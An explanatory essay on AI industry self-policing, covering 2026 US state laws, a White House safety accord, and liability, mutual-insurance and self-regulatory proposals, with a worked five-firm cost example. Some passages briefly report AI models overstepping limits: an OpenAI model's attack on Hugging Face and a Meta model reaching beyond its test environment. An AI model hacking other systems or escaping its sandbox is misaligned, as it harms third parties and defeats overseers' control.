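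The law did not cover the July attack on Hugging Face, in which nobody was hurt. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, thinks the narrower law was a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August, OpenAI called on the state to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had originally opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It may have changed its mind about the danger. It was also already under pressure to disclose its own incidents, so a stricter rule would have been little extra burden and would have made its rivals disclose theirs.

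New York's RAISE Act was originally broader. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 counted a model acting without a user's request as a safety incident if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. After the industry lobbied against the bill, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to resemble California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law that covers incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier*.

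These reports will do little to help developers police each other. California exempts them from its public records law and will publish only an anonymized summary each year, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. The first is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If it lists several incidents, careful developers will share the blame without knowing which developers to press. But with thresholds this high, the summary may contain very little.

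### Money in the 2026 elections

Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes separate AI rules in each state, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own committees to support state candidates friendly to AI.

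Anthropic spent on the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The prospect of regulation has divided developers politically because they face the same laws but disagree about which ones would hurt them.

The campaign against Bores also shows that people in the industry will spend money to punish someone they consider a threat to all of them, though in that case the target was a legislator rather than a careless rival.

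### The votes against data centers

On November 3, 2026, American voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject. According to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states, and the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. The measures would restrict construction in various ways, which could hurt all AI developers because they all need data centers.

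But safer models would not have won these votes. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* reports that opponents complain about utility bills, water use and air pollution. General distrust of AI may have added to the opposition, though the vote results cannot show how much. Paying for local power and water would help a developer in such votes more than inspecting a rival's training runs would.

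The companies and the White House have chosen that approach. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report that, according to Trump, executives agreed to give more money to local schools or take steps to reduce energy costs. These measures could reduce opposition to data centers without making any model safer.

### The White House accord

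On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The executives were Amodei of Anthropic, Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Musk of SpaceX's xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the lunch where the executives agreed to the accord, but neither company signed it, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

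The text fills one page. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes much of it, including the statement that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The accord sets out four layers of controls but gave no dates for them. The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with officials on December 3, reported by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

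| Layer | What each company should do | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment in training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems | Announce a plan by December 31; have minimum internal standards by January 31 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by December 31 |
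| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by December 31; no date for finishing an audit |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the work and receive the reports | Aim to meet by January 31 |

The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", contains no penalties. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* reports that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. None of the four layers lets one company inspect another, so an executive worried about a rival gains no power from the accord.

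The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The task force that oversees the accord may also let them form a self-regulatory organization, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and FTC chair Andrew Ferguson is a vice chair. A signatory that falsely claimed in public to have met the accord's terms could still face an FTC penalty for deception.

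#### What has changed since

By early December, none of the deadlines had passed. Anthropic and OpenAI had already let in outside evaluators, though Anthropic had promised to do so before the accord existed. A better test is whether Google, Meta, SpaceX and Nvidia hire credible auditors. If they do, the White House will have obtained audits that those companies' competitors had not obtained. The accord has already brought in SpaceX, which never joined the Frontier Model Forum.

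According to Stan, Politico's sources described Zuckerberg as the accord's chief architect. Meta had disclosed an incident in August in which a model reached beyond its test environment, but it is not known to have paused training or accepted embedded evaluators as a result. This weakens the idea that an accident of its own is enough to make a developer adopt costly safety measures. Helping to write a voluntary accord required much less of Meta than pausing training or accepting evaluators would have.

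The accord could still lead to something stricter. According to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law, and Amodei called it only "a start". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, treated it as a finished achievement, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

### Do officials punish one company or all of them?

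In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the US government could examine top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes the result as licensing in practice.

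Each of these actions restricted one company's models. During the 19 days that Anthropic's best models were unavailable, customers could buy a frontier model from a competitor. Such a penalty can help rivals, though the request to OpenAI suggests they were right to worry about the precedent.

Targeted penalties can still improve safety, even without peer enforcement. In the five-firm example, a firm adopts the practice if an accident would cost it more than about $16.7 billion, so a large enough fine on the firm at fault would give it sufficient reason to do so. But the penalty has to depend on whether the firm was careless. Officials acted against Anthropic before it had disclosed any of its incidents, and no comparable order against OpenAI is known to have followed the attack on Hugging Face. As of early November, the administration was also refusing to release information about its testing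 framework, according to The Information. A company that does not know what will get its model withdrawn may decide that good relations with officials protect it better than good safety work. Anthropic had poor relations with officials, and Basu calls Amodei a bogeyman of Trump's movement, but outsiders cannot tell whether politics influenced the June order.

### Is Amodei's plan regulatory capture?

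In November, Amodei proposed a federal law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term usually describes a regulator that serves the companies it is supposed to control, but critics also use it for a company that seeks rules mainly to hold back its competitors.

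The charge is plausible because Anthropic already does much of what the law would require, so its competitors would have more to change. A mandatory wait could also protect Anthropic's lead. Anthropic's revenue makes it easier for it to pay for evaluators than for a new entrant, although a law limited to frontier developers would spare most small companies.

Amodei's essay partly answers this by listing steps that Anthropic has taken without waiting for a law, to show that it believes in the principles. These include the delay in training its next model, which does not bind other developers. The power to block training could also hurt Anthropic more than most developers, because the government had already forced it to withdraw two models. But a published law with clear tests might suit Anthropic better than the unpredictable treatment it received in June.

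Both sides may be right, because a rule can enrich some of its supporters and still do what the others want. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists on principle and the bootleggers because the laws closed their competitors for the day. Legislators would learn more by asking whether each part of Amodei's plan reduces the danger, and whether a less restrictive rule would do the same, than by trying to establish Anthropic's motives. Sacks's objection also applies to the accord, which one of Anthropic's competitors drafted and which lets every signatory choose its own auditor.

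### Is the threat credible?

Fear of regulation can support peer enforcement only if developers believe that a careless rival will cause all of them to be regulated and that better conduct would prevent this. Nuclear operators had good reason to believe both, because the NRC could close their plants and had tightened its rules for all of them after one accident.

AI developers have less reason to fear regulation. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and the disclosures that followed tested how officials would respond to an alarming but limited accident. Ten weeks after OpenAI admitted responsibility, the federal response was a voluntary accord that Meta's chief executive had drafted. On the day of the accord, Trump promised never to "stifle" the technology and rejected calls for guardrails. The administration's proposed policy framework would override state AI laws without creating a new federal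 regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

If an AI model caused hundreds of deaths, Congress might pass harsh laws within weeks, whatever Trump had promised. Fear of such laws gives developers some reason to press each other on the worst risks, such as biological weapons, but much less reason to do so on smaller failures that might be early signs of a catastrophe.

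#### A government rescue

Developers may also expect the government to protect them from the consequences of an accident. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might guarantee some of the industry's borrowing for computer chips, then withdrew the suggestion after criticism. Sacks replied that there would be no federal bailout for AI, because other developers would replace any that failed.

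That reasoning is convincing for one company but not for all of them at once. Viral Acharya and Tanju Yorulmazer described this problem for banks in *Too Many to Fail* (2007). A government can let one bank close and have healthier banks buy it, but may have to rescue banks when many fail together. If AI developers expected a similar rescue, they would worry less about an accident that ruins the industry than about one that ruins only their own company. That would weaken the motive for peer enforcement in particular. There is no direct evidence that developers expect a rescue.

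#### Competition with China

Belief in a race with China seems to make a lasting restriction on all US developers less likely. Trump has described AI as a contest with no "second place", according to Rugaber and colleagues, and developers can use the same argument against almost any rule that slows them down. Amodei accepts part of this argument. He rejects a general pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Officials who share this view can still restrict one American company, as they did in June, because its competitors will keep working.

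The argument has limits. The rivalry between the United States and China has not prevented all cooperation, since they agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. A country with a comfortable lead could also be more careful without falling behind. Trump has said that the United States leads "by a lot", but he treats this as a reason to do less with China, asking, "Why would I want to do anything?"

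## Proposals to make AI developers answer for each other's accidents

The threat of regulation is too weak to make AI developers police each other, so several lawyers and researchers want the law to give developers a stronger reason to do so. Their proposals would make developers pay for each other's catastrophes, insure each other, or obey a common body that can suspend a model. All the proposals draw on ideas from older industries, and no legislature is known to have enacted any of them.

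### Paying what the firm at fault cannot

If an AI model did more damage than its developer could pay for, the victims would bear the rest. Lawyers call such a developer *judgment-proof*, and it has no financial reason to prevent the damage beyond what it can pay. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that the other frontier developers pay the remainder. The proposal is based on state guaranty funds, through which American insurers cover claims against a bankrupt insurer.

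Under *shared residual liability*:

1. A court finds a developer liable for a catastrophe.
2. The developer pays until it has nothing left.
3. The other frontier developers pay the remainder, and riskier companies pay larger shares.

The example of the five invented firms shows how this changes each firm's interest in the others' safety. Suppose each firm can pay at most $10 billion, and a catastrophe does $30 billion of damage to outsiders. The safety practice still costs $0.5 billion a year and cuts the yearly risk from 4 percent to 1 percent. To isolate the effect of the law, assume that a catastrophe doesn't harm rivals in any other way or bring them customers.

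| | No shared liability | Rivals pay once the firm at fault has nothing left | Rivals pay everything above $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm at fault pays | $10 billion | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| Each of four rivals pays | $0 | $5 billion | $6.25 billion |
| Victims bear | $20 billion | $0 | $0 |
| Yearly value of adoption to the adopter | $0.3 billion | $0.3 billion | $0.15 billion |
| Yearly value of that adoption to each rival | $0 | $0.15 billion | $0.19 billion |
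| Yearly value to all five firms | $0.3 billion | $0.9 billion | $0.9 billion |

Without shared liability, a firm that adopts the practice gains less than the practice costs, and its rivals gain nothing. Shared liability gives the five firms good reason to press each other to adopt it, because each adoption saves them a total of $0.9 billion a year.

The last column shows the danger of making rivals pay too soon. A firm that bears less of the cost of its own accidents has less reason to prevent them (*moral hazard*). The penalty needed to make it adopt the safety practice rises from $0.2 billion to $0.35 billion a year. Friedman thinks the cleanest safeguard is to make rivals pay only once the firm is bankrupt, but would consider exceptions, such as for a developer close to a major safety breakthrough. Friedman also argues that moral hazard gives rivals more reason to watch each other. It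 does in the example, but each rival's stake rises by only a quarter while the firm's own stake halves.

This plan does not require developers to inspect each other. Friedman expects them to arrange audits, share safety tools or insure each other once they have so much to lose from each other's accidents. But a developer that must pay its share can still refuse to let its rivals inspect it. If making that developer comply costs $0.2 billion a year, a rival that would save only $0.15 billion will not pay for it alone.

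Unequal shares could solve this problem. Suppose the largest firm's share is double that of the others. If a smaller firm causes the catastrophe, the largest pays $8 billion and the other three pay $4 billion each. Making the holdout adopt the practice is then worth $0.24 billion a year to the largest firm, enough for it to pay for enforcement alone. Friedman suggests estimating riskiness from measures such as computing power and revenue, which would produce shares like these. But those measures reflect a company's size more than how careful it is, so a large developer could adopt every safety practice and still owe the same share.

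The Price-Anderson Act, the closest precedent, did not lead nuclear operators to police each other. But it made each operator liable for so little that charging each AI developer billions might work better. A bankrupt developer's customers would also need another supplier, so its rivals could gain business. In the example, if each rival gained more than about $3.3 billion in business this way, pressing for the safety practice would no longer be in its financial interest.

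Friedman acknowledges the strongest objection, which is that rivals owe nothing unless a court first holds the developer liable. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, point out that developers' secrecy about testing and safety measures makes liability hard to establish. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, would make this easier by imposing *strict liability* for catastrophes caused by frontier models, so a developer would have to pay even if it had been careful (Tsalidis 2026, *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*). Victims would still need to show that the model caused the harm.

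### A mutual insurer owned by the developers

Trout would require a few frontier developers to insure against specified catastrophes, ideally through a mutual insurer that they own. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance startup, but states that the company did not fund the research. Dattani also argues for a mutual in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026). It would enforce standards, review members' incidents and pool their safety research. Trout thanks Dattani for comments, so the two proposals are not fully independent.

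Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover, and the policy could not exclude biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure. The policy also could not come from a *captive*, an insurer that covers only its parent company. Trout expects that the largest developers would otherwise use captives, which would do little to restrain them.

Ordinary insurers probably would not sell such policies. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that a few might offer cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, for a premium of 6 to 10 percent of that amount. Cyber insurance premiums are typically 0.05 to 0.5 percent of the cover. Insurers would probably refuse to cover much more than $500 million. Trout therefore proposes that the government encourage developers to form a mutual, which returns any surplus to its members, and threaten to create a more expensive pool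 of ordinary insurers if they do not.

Developers would pay through their premiums. The mutual would inspect them, perhaps using engineers on loan from its members, as INPO does. It could refuse to cover a developer that rejected a required practice, and that developer would break the law if it kept operating without insurance.

This power to refuse cover would matter more than the members' fear of paying claims. If the five firms split a $2 billion claim equally, each would pay $400 million. Each firm would then save only $12 million a year when another member adopted the safety practice, compared with $150 million under shared residual liability.

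Trout notes that almost all the best-known cases of insurers acting as effective regulators involve mutuals. Members understand each other's work, and they keep the savings when they prevent accidents. But companies may be more likely to form a mutual when they already trust each other and agree on good practice, so AI developers forced into one might not cooperate as well. More encouragingly, Friedman points out that many of the largest US law firms share mutual insurers despite competing fiercely. But lawyers' mistakes, unlike AI catastrophes, are probably common enough for an insurer to price.

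The main objection to the plan is that insurers may struggle to price the risk. Trout's case studies suggest that insurers price rare disasters fairly well if they have thought about them in advance, as with nuclear accidents. They were not prepared for the September 11 attacks or the long Covid-19 lockdowns. Trout concedes that an insurer may be unable to tell which developer's technology is riskier, but argues that it could still charge larger operations more and require certain precautions. Charging by size might discourage a developer from expanding too fast, but would not reward it for being careful.

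Requiring precautions works best when everyone knows which ones to take. Thomas points out that cyber insurers have recently reduced losses mainly by making customers adopt long-established measures, such as installing software updates promptly. AI developers have no similarly proven measures against catastrophes. Private insurers can provide only limited coverage even in nuclear power. Thomas reports that their pool offers policies of only $500 million, a quarter of what Trout wants for AI.

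A mutual would also need good liability law. Weil and Arnold (2025) warn in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance alone probably will not make companies bear the costs of the harm they cause. Courts often decide whether a company was careless by comparing it with the rest of its industry, so a mutual that insured the whole industry could reduce its claims by keeping everyone's standards low. Trout prefers strict liability partly for this reason.

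### A self-regulatory organization with government backing

Thomas's plan is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organization that polices more than 3,000 US brokerages under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Congress would create an agency like the SEC for AI and require every large developer to join the Frontier Model Forum, which would gain the power to write and enforce rules. Members' fees would fund the Forum. The plan does not depend on developers having to pay for an accident.

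Thomas describes how a rule might work:

1. A new model scores above a set level on a test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon.
2. The developer must run further tests and submit the results before releasing the model.
3. If the results are inadequate, the developer must make the model safer or keep it off the market.
4. If the developer releases it anyway, the Forum can suspend the model and impose a fine. If the Forum does nothing, the agency could go to court.

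A developer could not escape the Forum's rules by leaving, and in extreme cases the Forum could bar it from operating. The Forum now lacks such penalties. An antitrust exemption would let members agree on safety standards. The Forum could update minor rules immediately, subject to later review by the agency. Larger changes would take a few months.

The strongest objection is that companies would help run the Forum that is supposed to control them. Each member would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency. With the Forum's six current members, independent directors would need at least seven seats to have the majority that the SEC requires in finance. Thomas expects perhaps a dozen members. With so few, each would be powerful, but also easier for the agency and the public to watch.

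Thomas is less worried that members would use safety rules to keep out newcomers, because frontier models already cost billions of dollars to build. But established companies can also go easy on each other. In the "odd-eighths" scandal of 1994, dealers on the Nasdaq stock market, which already had a self-regulatory organization, turned out to have avoided quoting certain prices to increase their profit on each trade. The SEC responded by requiring more diverse boards, with seats for the public.

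The plan also faces a constitutional question, because Congress can give private bodies only limited power. Thomas would address this by letting the agency overrule the Forum's rules and penalties. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) reports that law professor Kevin Frazier has written a paper on whether such a body could survive a legal challenge. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, Steele (2026) argues from the history of finance that self-regulatory organizations can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. The agency's supervision of the Forum partly answers this objection.

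The idea has had some political support. In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering an independent watchdog to vet AI models with the industry's help, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). That month, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested the industry and the administration might soon agree on one. By the end of September they had agreed only on the voluntary White House accord.

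### Private regulators that can lose their licence

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes letting developers choose between competing private regulators. A government commission would license the regulators, and each would set standards and audit its members once a year. In return, victims could not sue a certified developer over harm caused by customers who misused its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

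The collective penalty falls on developers that share a lax regulator. Suppose companies A and B both choose the most lenient regulator. If it fails to supervise B properly and B's model does great harm, the commission can withdraw the regulator's licence, and then A loses its legal protection too.

Ball intends the penalty to stop developers from choosing lenient regulators. It gives developer A a reason to worry about developer B, but A's easiest response is to move to a stricter regulator. That might help the public tell careful companies from careless ones, but it would do little to improve the careless ones. Thomas adds that some regulators might specialize and have only a few members, which would further weaken the peer pressure. A commission might also hesitate to punish careful companies for a rival's accident. Ball calls the penalty a blunt instrument and would reserve it for serious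 misconduct.

Developers would presumably pay for their own certification, since Ball expects regulators to compete on cost. A developer that refused to join would remain under ordinary liability law, so the incentive to join depends on how much developers fear lawsuits over misuse.

The protection would not have helped OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face, because Ball would keep developers liable for harm done by models they are using themselves. A private regulator could still set standards for such tests. However, Ball's plan could conflict with Friedman's, because rivals cannot take on a liability that the law has removed. One of Ball's suggested variations would reduce the conflict by weakening or removing the protection for harm above some limit, such as $500 million in property damage.

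### Comparisons with other industries

In Free Systems, Hall compares self-government in nuclear power, finance and product safety testing, and finds that it is more credible when it meets four conditions. Hall warns against reading too much into a few cases, but the conditions bring out differences between the proposals:

| Proposal | Independent experts assess members | Staying out is costly | Participation is broad | An outside authority backs the scheme |
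|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared residual liability | Not required | Developers cannot avoid the bill, but can refuse inspection | Yes, among US frontier developers | Courts |
| Mutual insurer | Partly, since developers own it | Yes | Yes, among US frontier developers | A law requiring insurance |
| Supervised self-regulatory organization | Partly, since members sit on the board | Yes | Yes, among US frontier developers | A federal agency |
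| Licensed private regulators | Yes, if the commission insists on independence | Only if developers fear lawsuits over misuse | Uncertain, because joining is voluntary | A government commission |

Hall helped design Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule the company's decisions about what users may post. The board has independent experts and legal authority over Meta, but it has not attracted industry-wide participation. Hall also notes that nuclear power stagnated in the United States for decades after INPO's founding, even as its safety record improved. Developers that pay for a similar body may therefore not get the public support they want.

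Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, are more hopeful about voluntary schemes. They draw eight lessons from aviation and nuclear power, where they consider industry bodies key to improving safety, and argue that similar bodies could help reduce the risks of frontier AI. But the bodies in those industries worked alongside regulators who could ground an airline or close a reactor. They also chose the two industries because joint bodies there seem to have worked, so these cases cannot show how often such bodies fail, as Responsible Care did on pollution.

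In the RAND research report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven schemes that enforce security standards in US industries, including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They then compared four ways of getting AI developers to protect their models from theft and misuse. They rated mandatory government standards high for security and compliance, but expected them to burden developers most. Making secure practices a condition of selling to the federal government was rated in the middle. An industry-run certificate scored medium-low for security and compliance, and purely voluntary cooperation scored low.

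These ratings are the researchers' judgments, based partly on interviews, and they concern security more than accidents. The industry-run certificate in the comparison was voluntary, so the ratings do not count against Thomas's plan. If anything, they support Thomas's view that membership has to be compulsory.

### Foreign developers and damage no one can repay

An American law could make foreign developers join a scheme before selling in the United States, but it could not easily control a model that anyone can download. The law could also put American companies at a disadvantage. In the five-firm example, sharing liability costs each firm an expected $0.8 billion a year if none of its rivals adopts the practice, and $0.2 billion if all of them do. A foreign competitor outside the scheme would avoid that cost, and its accidents could still turn the public against the whole industry.

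An international scheme would have to look fair to countries that are behind in AI. The Baruch Plan was an American proposal after the Second World War to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. According to research that Hatz describes, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China might see a mutual or self-regulatory organization run by American developers the same way. Under "Chips for Peace", another proposal that Hatz reviews, participating countries would restrict the supply of advanced computer chips to countries that stayed out. That would be a strong penalty, but governments would have to impose it.

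Some catastrophes would also be too large for the whole industry to pay for. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. The five invented firms have $50 billion between them, which would cover about 0.3 percent of that. Real developers have more money, but none could pay for damage on that scale. Once a catastrophe is large enough to bankrupt every firm, the prospect of even more damage gives them no further financial reason to be careful.

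Trout suggests that this may matter less than it seems, because beyond a certain point greater liability probably would not make companies much more careful. That may be true of ordinary precautions, but it is less convincing when the safest choice is not to build a model at all, since a developer might give up a model only if building it risked an enormous loss.

Thomas argues that a regulator must therefore act before the harm occurs, which the Forum or a mutual could do by setting conditions in advance. But many of the rules Thomas suggests apply when a model is released, which is too late to prevent an incident like the attack on Hugging Face. Inspectors would also need the power to stop a developer's training and internal tests.
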